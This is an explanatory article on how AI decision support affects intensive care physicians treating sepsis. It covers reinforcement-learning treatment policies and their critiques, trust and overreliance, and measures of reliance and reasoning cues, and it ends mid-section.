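# How AI decision support affects physicians' reasoning in intensive care: reasoning cues, overreliance and calibrated trust

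## What must be decided in treating sepsis, and what can AI contribute?

A decision support system is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Intensive care units, which treat patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail, suit such software because their monitors and laboratories produce a lot of data on every patient. Newer systems use artificial intelligence (AI) to warn that a patient is getting worse, estimate the chance of death or propose a drug dose. Much of the research on these systems concerns their accuracy. Fewer studies examine how the advice affects physicians' reasoning, including whether it prompts them to reassess the patient, consider another option or make a mistake. Researchers have studied these effects most closely in sepsis, where physicians must act within hours and often no option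 is clearly best.

### Sepsis and its treatments

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It is involved in about one in five deaths worldwide, according to *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). Physicians treat the infection with antibiotics and by controlling its source, for instance by draining an abscess. In many patients, the blood vessels also widen and leak, blood pressure falls, and the organs receive too little blood. Physicians must therefore keep blood pressure and flow adequate at the same time as they treat the infection. This is called hemodynamic management, and it relies mainly on fluids, vasopressors and, later, diuretics.

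Intravenous fluid, usually a salt solution, refills the circulation so that the heart has more to pump. If a patient receives too much, the excess leaks into the tissues and collects in the lungs, which is called volume overload. Vasopressors, usually starting with norepinephrine, raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. They add almost no volume, which helps when a patient has already had plenty of fluid, but they can contribute to irregular heart rhythms. Diuretics protect the organs from overload by making the kidneys excrete fluid given earlier, but removing too much too soon can lower blood pressure again.

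A hypothetical 72-year-old man has pneumonia and a long history of heart failure. He has had three litres of fluid since the morning. His mean arterial pressure (the average pressure over a heartbeat) is 58 millimetres of mercury, below the usual target of 65. He is passing little urine, and he needs more oxygen than he did at noon. The low urine output may mean his kidneys need more blood flow, which would be a reason to give more fluid. The rising oxygen need may mean fluid is already filling his lungs, which would be a reason to withhold fluid and perhaps give a diuretic, or it may only mean the pneumonia is spreading. Norepinephrine would raise his blood pressure without adding fluid, but his weak heart would then have to pump against narrower vessels.

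Guidelines answer only some of his physician's questions. For septic shock, the severe form of sepsis with persistently low blood pressure, international guidelines recommend starting with norepinephrine and salt solutions, and adding a second vasopressor, vasopressin, if the pressure stays too low, according to the magazine CHEST Physician. This supports starting norepinephrine here, but leaves open whether to give another half litre of fluid as well and when to start removing fluid. The guidelines are incomplete because the evidence is. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) lists what decades of research had not settled: how much fluid an individual needs, which patients need vasopressors and when, how to balance the two, and what targets to aim for. Even the blood pressure target of 65 is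 less certain than it looks, since the randomised trials the paper cites found no difference in mortality between targets.

### How physicians reason about the next step

Psychologists have several accounts of how a physician uses findings like these to form a plan. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI information affects sepsis decisions, draws on four of them. In the hypothetico-deductive account, the physician forms a few hypotheses early and then looks for information that would confirm them or rule them out. For the man with pneumonia, the hypotheses might be that he is still short of fluid, that his heart is failing, or that the infection is getting worse, and an ultrasound scan of the heart would help to distinguish between them. Teachers often present this as the way physicians should reason.

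Experienced physicians under time pressure often work differently. According to illness script theory, they have structured memories of how particular diseases present and match the patient against them, so an intensivist may suspect an overfilled, failing heart within a minute of reaching the bed. The recognition-primed decision model extends this to the choice of treatment. The expert recognises a familiar pattern, thinks of a plan that fits it, checks the plan for problems, and considers another only if the first fails. Dual process theory is broader and distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, effortful analysis (System 2). A physician may use both on one patient, seeing heart failure at a glance and then working through the laboratory results to check that impression.

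Physicians can also treat a little and watch. If it is unclear whether the man needs fluid, his physician can give a quarter of a litre over several minutes and see whether his pressure and blood flow improve. If they do, more fluid makes sense. If only his breathing gets worse, the physician has learned this with fairly little harm to him. The plan therefore stays provisional for hours, and a program that proposes one dose may be settling a question that the physician wants to leave open. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that recommendations can fail to influence experts partly because they arrive as a second opinion, after the expert has formed a judgement.

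### Alerts, scores and recommenders

Much of the AI research on sepsis has aimed at detecting it early. Early-warning systems monitor the patient's record and raise an alert when the data suggest that sepsis is developing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological systematic review of validation and performance*, attribute the limited adoption of these systems to inconsistent validation and possible bias. Risk scores estimate the probability of an outcome, such as death in hospital or the need for a second vasopressor, without recommending an action. Either tool may lead a physician to assess a patient more closely, but neither provides a plan for managing the patient's blood pressure.

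AI systems that propose a treatment plan have received less attention. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such a system, describes AI research on sepsis treatment as relatively scarce. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* distinguishes three kinds of AI tool for managing fluids: those that forecast how much fluid a patient will need, those that estimate whether the circulation will respond to fluid, and those that learn a whole sequence of doses. One early forecast used first-day data from 3,014 intensive care patients on vasopressors to predict their fluid needs on the second day, and its best model reached an accuracy of 77.8%. However, hospital records show how much fluid physicians gave, which may not be the amount that would have been best for the patient, so an accurate forecast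 can reproduce physicians' bad habits.

Systems that learn sequences of doses try to overcome this by searching for past choices that led to survival. Some compare the patient with the most similar earlier patients. The best-known system uses reinforcement learning.

### Building the AI Clinician

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for sequences of decisions in which each choice changes the situation facing the next. A program learning a game can play millions of rounds and keep what works. Programs can't experiment on patients this way, so medical researchers use records of past treatment instead. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented such a system, the AI Clinician, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

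They started with 17,083 intensive care admissions of adults with sepsis at a Boston teaching hospital, taken from the MIMIC-III research database. They divided up to 72 hours of each admission into four-hour blocks and described each block by 48 variables, including age, other diseases, vital signs, laboratory results and treatments. A clustering algorithm sorted similar blocks into 750 groups, called "states". The method then treats all patients in the same state as alike.

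The researchers then divided fluid doses into five levels, none and four ranges of increasing volume, and did the same for vasopressor doses. Each combination of a fluid level and a vasopressor level is an "action", giving 25 actions. They counted how often patients in state $s$ who received action $a$ were in state $s'$ four hours later, and used these counts to calculate the transition probability $T(s',s,a)$. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, to keep the program from choosing treatments that physicians hardly ever gave.

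The reward defines success. A patient alive after 90 days earned +100 and a patient who died earned −100, with no credit along the way for a better blood pressure. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that assigns actions to states. Its value in a state is the reward that a patient starting there can expect on average if the policy governs every later dose:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}T(s',s,a)\,\big[R(s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

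Here $R(s')$ is the reward for reaching $s'$, and $\gamma$, which the researchers set at 0.99, makes a late reward count slightly less than an early one. The algorithm starts with a random policy, calculates these values, switches every state to the action with the highest expected return, and repeats the last two steps until the policy stops changing. The result is the learned policy. To advise on the man with pneumonia, the program would find the state closest to his current measurements and look up the dose the policy assigns to it.

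The researchers then applied the policy to the records of 79,073 admissions at 128 other American hospitals. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the physicians had given. Patients had received vasopressors 17% of the time, compared with 30% under the policy. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the policy's. The researchers also estimated the policy's value from the old records, using a method that gives most weight to patients whose real treatment resembled the policy's advice. On the scale from −100 to +100, the policy scored a median of 84.5 and the physicians 56.9.

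### What the critics found

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that a policy of never giving either treatment, which the original paper had included for comparison, also outscored the physicians in most of the 500 versions of the model. Few intensivists would believe this result. Jeter and colleagues attributed it to a population made up largely of healthier patients and a scoring method that gives almost no weight to cases in which the policy differs from what the physicians did. Patients who died despite good treatment therefore count against the physicians but barely count against a policy that would have treated them differently.

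Jeter and colleagues also criticized the design's use of four-hour blocks. Within one block, a patient's pressure can collapse, a physician can start a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The block's summary may then show a normal pressure and a vasopressor, and an algorithm could learn that patients with normal pressure should get a vasopressor. The training doesn't reward short-term improvement, so nothing in it corrects this error. Jeter and colleagues also built their own version from 5,366 patients, using one-hour blocks, and showed one patient whose pressure was below 65 for much of a 15-hour stretch while the program advised no treatment.

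Komorowski and colleagues replied within weeks, pointing out that the rebuilt program was a different model and that one patient's chart proves little. The program's training data also covered only patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, they noted, which removes the hard question of whether to start at all. They defended rewarding survival alone, and not blood pressure, by citing trials in which improving short-term measurements had led to worse survival. They also described their work as a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready as a medical device".

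Komorowski and colleagues' reply is convincing on the rebuilt version but weaker on the no-treatment policy. They explained that when the scoring method evaluates a policy of giving no drugs, it discards every patient who received one and so counts only the healthiest. The AI Clinician gave more vasopressor than physicians did, so in their view it could not have benefited in the same way. They may be right, but their explanation means that the score depends on which patients are counted, and the score alone doesn't show how much of the AI Clinician's lead comes from that. Their safety figures are also less reassuring than they intended. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of physicians' decisions matched the program's advice. In the other 237, nearly a third, the program recommended something physicians did 5% of the time or less.

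The difficulty goes beyond one system, and three of the AI Clinician's makers had already helped to document it in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018). For that paper, they and their colleagues trained treatment policies on data from 19,275 sepsis patients in the same database. The policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Physicians treat such patients aggressively, and many of them die anyway. The data contain almost no very sick patients who went untreated, so the algorithm can rate this rarely tried option above aggressive treatment, which has a poor record. This is confounding, because severe illness leads to both aggressive treatment and death, and so makes the treatment look harmful.

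The same researchers tested how much the advice depends on the way patients are grouped into states. They sorted the measurements into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and then repeated the procedure four times with different random starting points for the clustering. The later policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original policy fell to 14%. These models were deliberately simple, and the AI Clinician's developers had chosen theirs from 500 candidates. Still, a physician would want to know that a different random starting point might have changed the recommended dose.

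A year later, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, turned these concerns into three questions for readers of such studies: whether the program had every variable that influenced the physicians, how much data bears on the new policy, and whether the policy will behave as intended on future patients. On the second question, they reported that in one sepsis evaluation of 3,855 patients, the effective number whose treatment matched the proposed policy was a few dozen. Fewer patients match as the sequence of decisions gets longer. They concluded that the approach is most reliable for refining what physicians already do and least reliable for discovering new treatments.

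### OVISS and the evidence since

Later work addressed some of these criticisms. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied the much narrower question of when physicians should add vasopressin for a patient already on norepinephrine. In each one-hour block, the program chose only whether to start vasopressin. Its reward combined survival with short-term signs such as blood pressure and serum lactate, a marker of poor circulation. The researchers trained it on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

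Under the learned rule, 87% of those patients would have received vasopressin, compared with the 31% who actually did. They would also have started it at a lower dose of norepinephrine, a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute rather than 0.37. When care in a given hour agreed with the rule, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

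This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the AI Clinician, but the result is fragile. It lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour blocks and when they gave every part of the reward equal weight. They calculated that an unmeasured variable could explain the whole association if it were linked to both agreement with the rule and mortality by a factor of about 1.46. Links of that strength are plausible in intensive care, and the model had no information on the source of the infection or on how soon physicians brought it under control. Natalie Achamallah, who directs critical care education at the Californian health system Cottage Health, told CHEST Physician that OVISS does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions. However, she took it as showing that earlier vasopressin improves outcomes, which is a stronger conclusion than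 an analysis of old records supports.

Other studies have also found that the length of the time block matters, an issue Jeter and colleagues raised in 2019. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, got the best overall performance and stability from blocks of one and two hours. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, which reports a simulated trial, found that training on fixed blocks can produce policies that perform badly when decisions come at irregular intervals, as they do at the bedside. The usual checks against old records did not detect the problem because those records had been resampled in the same way.

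No one has yet shown that such a policy helps patients. The systematic review *Does reinforcement learning improve outcomes* (2024) found that every study in intensive care reported a policy better than the clinicians', but all the comparisons were retrospective and none demonstrated improved patient outcomes. The OVISS rule was not tried on live patients either, and its authors call for randomised trials before anyone uses it at the bedside. New policies still rely on retrospective data. For example, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, derived a policy for steroid doses from hospital records and checked it against another set of records.

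### Why correct advice is hard to define

Suppose the man with pneumonia gets norepinephrine and no more fluid, and dies on the fourth day. His death does not show that the plan was wrong, because some patients die even with the best possible care, nor would his survival have shown that it was right. Finding out would require treating the same man the other way from the same hour and comparing the results, which is impossible. Large databases have the same problem, because each patient in them received only one course of treatment. Randomised trials do better, but they establish only which treatment works better on average in a group. Even if a trial finds no difference between two fluid strategies, one of them could be much better for patients with heart failure and worse for others.

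Physicians speak of equipoise when present evidence favours none of the options. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that some sepsis treatments still lead to lower mortality than others, but the physician cannot necessarily know which at the time of deciding. Physicians' choices therefore vary. In their experiment with 228 critical care physicians and six difficult written cases, physicians without AI advice chose, between them, an average of 7.7 different plans per case, out of 14 to 16 available.

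A program that reads X-rays can often be checked against a diagnosis confirmed later. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) points out that hemodynamic management in sepsis has no such gold standard, so researchers need a substitute to judge whether advice is good or bad. One is the estimated value of a policy in old records, which has the weaknesses Gottesman and colleagues described. Another is expert opinion. For the six written cases, a panel of five sepsis experts rated every possible plan before the experiment began, and a physician's choice counted as optimal if the panel had rated it so. That standard is reasonable, and probably the best available for a case on paper, but it measures agreement with experienced colleagues. If the panel misjudged a case, the experiment would count a physician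 who rightly rejected the AI's advice as mistaken.

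## When does a physician rely on AI too much or too little?

Suppose, despite these difficulties, that someone knows the best plan for the man with pneumonia is to start norepinephrine and give no more fluid. If a decision support system recommends this plan and his physician gives him another half litre of fluid anyway, she has relied on the system too little. If it recommends the half litre and she gives it for that reason, she has relied on the system too much. Psychologists and engineers described both errors long before AI reached hospitals, and many of their terms come from research on cockpits and factories.

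### Trust and reliance

Reliance is what a physician does with the AI's advice, and trust is an attitude that influences reliance. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that much later research builds on, defines trust as the attitude that "an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is uncertain and has something to lose. Lee and See argue that beliefs about a machine shape trust, which shapes the intention to use the machine. People act on that intention only if circumstances allow, so an operator who trusts a machine completely may still not use it if there is no time to switch it on.

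How much a physician trusts an AI program can therefore differ from how much they rely on it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that the adviser's suggestion is still the best available. Similarly, a junior physician alone at night may doubt a dosing program's figure but follow it because she doubts her own more. The consultant who arrives in the morning may trust the program but overrule it because an ultrasound scan has just shown that the patient's heart is barely contracting. On a questionnaire, the consultant would report more trust than the junior physician, although only she relied on the program.

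Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which low trust went together with too much reliance. Eighty students tracked a target on a screen and watched several gauges, as a pilot might. Half of them also had an automated aid that prompted them to press certain buttons. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges never were. The aid was correct 94% of the time, and the students estimated about 82% on average, but they still obeyed it about two-thirds of the time when it contradicted the gauges. Estimated reliability is only one part of trust, but the students' low estimate would have suggested that they would use the aid too little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, likewise concludes that trust scores do not show whether people relied on the right advice.

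### Overreliance, under-reliance and automation bias

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting it, often because of false alarms. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation failed and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Researchers on AI advice now mostly speak of overreliance, which is following wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting or ignoring correct advice. Under-reliance gets less attention in medicine, but *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that it is the more common failure in some settings.

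One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. Skitka distinguishes two resulting errors. In a commission error, a person follows an automated instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, a physician might raise the norepinephrine dose on a program's advice although the patient's blood pressure has already recovered. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not detect it. A physician might overlook a patient whose lactate has doubled since the morning because no sepsis alert sounded. An omission error counts as overreliance only if the system's silence counts as advice. Treating silence as advice is reasonable for an alarm that monitors every patient, but makes little sense for a program that physicians consult when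 they want a dose.

Skitka's students made both errors. On six occasions, the aid gave no prompt although a gauge or the map called for a response. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. However, students with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, about 89 compared with 84. Evidence of automation bias is therefore not in itself a reason to do without a system.

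Intensivists have far more expertise than students in a simulator, but it may protect them less than one would hope. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. Complacency arose when other tasks competed for people's attention, as they do on most intensive care shifts.

### Calibrated trust

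Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust above that level is overtrust and can lead to misuse, while trust below it is distrust and can lead to disuse. They also describe resolution and specificity, which matter at least as much for a physician. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with the system's capability. Specificity is how closely that trust is tied to a particular function of the system, or to its capability at a particular moment.

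A program might give good advice on vasopressors and poor advice on fluids, and do worst in patients with heart failure. A physician who trusts all its advice moderately may be right about its average performance but still trust it too much or too little for nearly every patient. For the man with pneumonia, she should trust its norepinephrine dose more than its fluid dose, and because he has heart failure, she should trust both less than she otherwise would. She should trust them even less if the program is using six-hour-old blood results.

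She can only do this if she has some sign of where the program is weak. With the AI Clinician, one such sign would have been a recommended dose that physicians seldom gave to similar patients. An unusual dose can still be a good one, so this would have been a reason to assess the patient more carefully, not to reject the dose.

### Why agreement is a poor measure

Experimenters can't observe calibration directly, so they usually count decisions. If the advice is either right or wrong, and the physician either follows or rejects it, there are four possible outcomes:

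| | Physician follows the advice | Physician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

A physician's overall rate of agreement with the system combines the two cells in the left-hand column, which hides the difference between them. In an invented example, two physicians each make 100 decisions about whether to give more fluid or withhold it. The system's advice is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20, and each physician follows it 80 times.

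| | Right advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Physician A** | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 92 |
| **Physician B** | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |

Physician A is good at telling right advice from wrong. Physician B follows 80% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice, so she does no better than if she had followed a random 80% of the recommendations. Her rate of agreement and the program's reliability are both 80%, so she looks perfectly calibrated on that measure. But she would have made 12 more correct decisions by following every recommendation.

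Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out the general case for choices between two options. If advice is right seven times in ten and a person follows seven of the ten recommendations, the person can end up with ten, eight, six or four correct decisions. Now let the advice be right with probability $p$, and let someone who can't tell right advice from wrong follow a share $a$ of it. The expected share of correct decisions is

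$$ap+(1-a)(1-p)$$

Here $ap$ is the share of cases in which the person follows right advice, and $(1-a)(1-p)$ is the share in which they reject wrong advice. For Physician B, this gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If the system is right more than half the time, the result can't exceed $p$, so someone who can't tell right advice from wrong can at best match the system's accuracy. Eight of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review nevertheless reported how often people agreed with the AI, which describes their behaviour but can't show whether it was sensible.

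### What the physician would have done anyway

The four-cell table also leaves out the physician's own first thought. If she had already decided on norepinephrine when the program recommended it, her agreement reveals nothing about reliance. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people decide, then show them the advice, and then let them revise their decision. They count only the cases in which the first decision and the advice differ, and calculate two ratios:

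$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{cases of switching from a wrong decision to right advice}}{\text{all cases with a wrong first decision and right advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{cases of keeping a right decision despite wrong advice}}{\text{all cases with a right first decision and wrong advice}}$$

Someone who always recognised the better answer would score 1 on both measures. Overreliance here means giving up a right decision for wrong advice. This is narrower than in the four-cell table, which also includes physicians who would have made the program's mistake without its help. The narrower meaning is better for judging the effect of the advice, because it counts only mistakes the advice caused, not those it failed to prevent.

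Either ratio is easy to misread on its own. Schemmer and colleagues tested both on paid online participants who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Among the 100 who received advice without explanations, relative self-reliance was 72% and relative AI reliance was 30%. Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong. But it also means that participants switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. They mostly kept their first answers, whether the advice was right or wrong.

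Asking for a first decision also has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions don't begin with one, and that people who have committed to an answer may stay anchored to it. These experiments may therefore underestimate the influence of a recommendation already on the screen when the physician starts thinking about the patient.

### Measuring a change of dose

With a dose, a physician can also move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

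$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final dose}-\text{initial dose}}{\text{advised dose}-\text{initial dose}}$$

A value of 0 means that the physician ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. The value is negative if she moved away from the advice and greater than 1 if she went beyond it. If the program advises the dose she had already chosen, the value is undefined.

Suppose a physician plans to give norepinephrine at 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute, the program advises 0.30, and she settles on 0.20. The weight of advice is (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.5. If the patient's mean arterial pressure is 54 mmHg and his organs are short of blood, the higher dose probably helps him. But if the pressure sensor on his arterial line is mounted too high, the reading is falsely low. His true pressure might be 70 mmHg, and the higher dose would then raise his risk of an irregular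 heart rhythm without helping him. The weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether following the advice was good for the patient.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) used the formula in a simulated ward. Thirty-eight intensive care physicians chose doses of fluid and norepinephrine before and after seeing recommendations, some of them deliberately unsafe. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, although the physicians said they would stop the unsafe ones far more often. The same weight can represent very different changes in treatment. A physician who moves halfway from a dose of 0.10 to a recommended 0.30 adds 0.10, but moving halfway to a dangerous 0.90 adds 0.40.

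### Complementary performance

A hospital that keeps physicians in charge of AI-supported decisions presumably hopes that the two together will do better than either would alone. Researchers call this complementary performance. If $P$ is the share of correct decisions, it requires that

$$P_{\text{physician with AI}}>\max(P_{\text{physician}},\,P_{\text{AI}})$$

If Physician A makes 75 correct decisions unaided, her 92 with the program is better than she or the program, with 80, would have done alone. If Physician B makes 60 unaided, the program has helped her reach 68, but it would still have done better alone. Experiments that added explanations to the advice have rarely found complementary performance, in which a person and a program together do better than either alone, according to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023).

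Good calibration does not guarantee that a physician will be right more often than the program. Physician B agreed with the program about as often as it was right, but this didn't help her because she couldn't tell which advice was wrong. Even a physician with much finer judgement can do so only if something distinguishes wrong advice from right advice. Schemmer and colleagues separate systematic errors, which have a pattern that people might learn to recognise, from random errors, which have none. Poor fluid advice in heart failure would be a systematic error. Suppose all the program's errors are random, and a physician correctly judges that in every case it has an 80% chance of being right and she has a 75% chance. She should then always follow its advice. Her trust is perfectly calibrated, but she is right only as often as the program.

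A physician may also recognise bad advice without knowing what to do instead. In the invented example, rejecting the wrong option was enough because there were only two options, but the difficult sepsis cases described earlier had many more. If Physician A faced such cases, rejected the same 16 wrong recommendations and found a good alternative for only four of them, she would make 80 correct decisions, no more than the program.

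The more accurate a system is, the less often a physician can overrule it and still improve on its accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that, when there are two options, a person using a system with accuracy $p$ can outperform it only by following more than $2p-1$ of its recommendations. That threshold is 60% for a system that is 80% accurate and 80% for one that is 90% accurate. A physician who overrules the 90% accurate system in one of every five cases can at most equal it, even if she catches all its mistakes.

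People can achieve complementary performance without relying on advice perfectly, as Physician A's eight errors show. Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as any pattern of reliance that achieves complementary performance, which is too strict. They mention automation that is right 99% of the time, used by a person who is right half the time. Always following the automation is the sensible policy, but it fails their definition because the result only equals the automation's own performance.

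### Cases that do not fit the table

The four-cell table, the two ratios and the test for complementary performance all require someone to know which decision was right. Festor and colleagues could not know the best doses for their simulated patients, so they called advice unsafe only if it involved extreme over- or underdosing. This rule is defensible for testing whether physicians catch dangerous advice, but it can't be used to classify advice to give the man with pneumonia another half litre, which is the kind of choice his physician faces.

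Even the time at which sepsis begins depends on the standard used. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports that 153 clinicians, who read vignettes based on eight real cases, recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the onset time given by Sepsis-3, a widely used definition of the condition. If a physician starts antibiotics before an alarm that follows Sepsis-3 has sounded, then by that definition the alarm was correct and she relied on it too little. The clinicians' recommendations suggest that she may have been right to disregard it.

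The table also includes only accepting or rejecting advice. Lee and See acknowledge that reliance is often a matter of degree and say they simplify it to keep the discussion manageable. The title of *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, the study of intensive care clinicians mentioned earlier, adds negotiation as a third possibility. If the program recommends half a litre, the man's physician might give a quarter of a litre and watch his breathing. This is advice adaptation, which means changing a plan towards the advice without adopting it as given. She might also find that both her first plan and the program's were poor and think of a better one. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases in which the person and the AI make the same mistake and the person then corrects it, because they consider this collaboration rather than reliance.

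Advice can change a physician's thinking without changing the dose. The recommendation of half a litre might remind her that nobody has examined the man's heart since the morning, and she might order an ultrasound scan before giving any fluid. Researchers who study reasoning cues, the separate pieces of AI information on a screen, would count that as an influence on her decision. If the scan leads her to withhold the fluid, her decision counts only as a rejection of the advice in the four-cell table.

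## How do separate pieces of AI information change a physician's reasoning?

A screen that recommends half a litre of fluid for the man with pneumonia may also show his risk of death, the findings that make him unusual, or how often other physicians gave fluid to patients like him. Any of these could change his physician's mind, and they could support different decisions. Most research on AI advice treats such a screen as one recommendation, with an explanation to help the user decide whether to accept it. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, the 2026 study of sepsis decisions mentioned earlier, Sivaraman and colleagues treat it as a collection of reasoning cues, each of which can influence the decision by itself.

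They also judge a cue by whether it moves the physician's thinking towards a decision, even if she never accepts or rejects anything, rather than by whether she relies on it appropriately. They expected each kind of cue to have recurring effects, which they call patterns of influence. The physician's own actions can also produce new cues, for example when she selects diuretics on an interactive screen and the risk estimate changes. But a cue can move a physician towards a bad decision as easily as a good one, so a cue that is valuable in this sense won't necessarily improve treatment.

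### One model behind every cue

The researchers trained a single model to find similar patients, and calculated every cue from what had happened to those patients. If they had trained a separate model for each cue, chance differences in training might have made the cues inconsistent with one another.

The data came from MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive care records from an American academic hospital, and covered 30,398 patients with suspected sepsis, each followed for about five days in four-hour steps. The researchers trained the model on half of these patients and kept the other half for evaluation and for choosing test cases. During training, the model received records in which some values were wrong or missing, and learned to restore the originals. Doing this well requires learning which measurements tend to occur together. The model represents a patient's state at each step as a list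 of numbers, and patients in similar states get similar lists.

For a new patient, the program finds the 100 patients whose numbers are closest, called nearest neighbours. In a later paper on the same model, Sivaraman and colleagues explain that they also matched neighbours on a standard score for the severity of organ failure. They sorted treatments into twelve plans, which combine four choices about volume (no fluid, up to a litre, more than a litre, or diuretics) with three about vasopressors (none, one or several). The estimated risk of death under plan $a$ is a simple proportion:

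$$\text{risk}(a)=\frac{\text{neighbours who received plan } a \text{ and died in hospital}}{\text{neighbours who received plan } a}$$

Suppose 30 of the 100 neighbours of the man with pneumonia received up to a litre of fluid and one vasopressor, and 12 of them died. Another 20 received diuretics and one vasopressor, and four died. The estimated death rates are 40% and 20%, so the program would favour diuretics. The man's physician can follow this calculation much more easily than the AI Clinician's, but confounding can distort both. Physicians may have given diuretics mainly to patients who were already recovering, and matching on severity corrects for this only as far as the severity score captures what physicians saw at the bedside.

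The groups are also small. The interactive screens gave no estimate for a plan that fewer than ten neighbours had received, and in a group of ten, one death changes the estimate by ten percentage points. The model's overall mortality predictions had an AUROC of 0.742, which means that, given one patient who died and one who survived, it would assign the higher risk to the one who died about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The AUROC doesn't measure whether the program ranks treatments correctly.

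### Eight cues and seven screens

Sivaraman and colleagues built eight cues from the neighbours' records. The examples in the table are invented for the man with pneumonia.

| Code | Cue | What it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1** | Consistent features | Up to three findings that are most consistent among his neighbours | Low blood pressure |
| **R2** | Unusual features | Findings that differ most from his neighbours' | History of heart failure |
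| **R3** | Risk score | How many neighbours had a particular outcome | 35 of 100 died in hospital |
| **R4** | Difference in plan-dependent risk | Whether neighbours who received a plan had a different risk from the others | Mortality was lower with diuretics |
| **R5** | Action common among peers | How often neighbours received a plan | 30 of 100 received fluid |
| **R6** | One consensus peer action | Whether more than 60% of neighbours received the same plan | 70 of 100 received a vasopressor |
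| **R7** | Plan mention | A plan that appears on the screen | Diuretics are one of the options in a menu |
| **R8** | Recommended plan | A plan presented as the best | Stop fluids and start norepinephrine |

For R4, R5 and R6, a negative result also counts as a cue. A physician might respond to learning that two plans had similar risks, that hardly anyone chose her plan, or that her peers had no consensus. The researchers separated very high or low risk scores from moderate ones because they expected them to prompt different reasoning.

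Seven interfaces combined the cues. Case Features listed the consistent and unusual findings. Treatment Risk gave a single score for the chance that the patient would receive vasopressors after 12 hours, and Mortality Risk gave one for the chance of death in hospital. Both also had an interactive version, in which the physician selected a plan and saw the risk among neighbours who had received it, whether that risk differed significantly from the risk under other plans, and how common the plan was. Prior Clinician Actions showed how often neighbours had received each treatment but not what happened to them. Treatment Recommendation only named a plan, but it still contained two cues, because recommending a plan also means mentioning it.

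### Listening to physicians think

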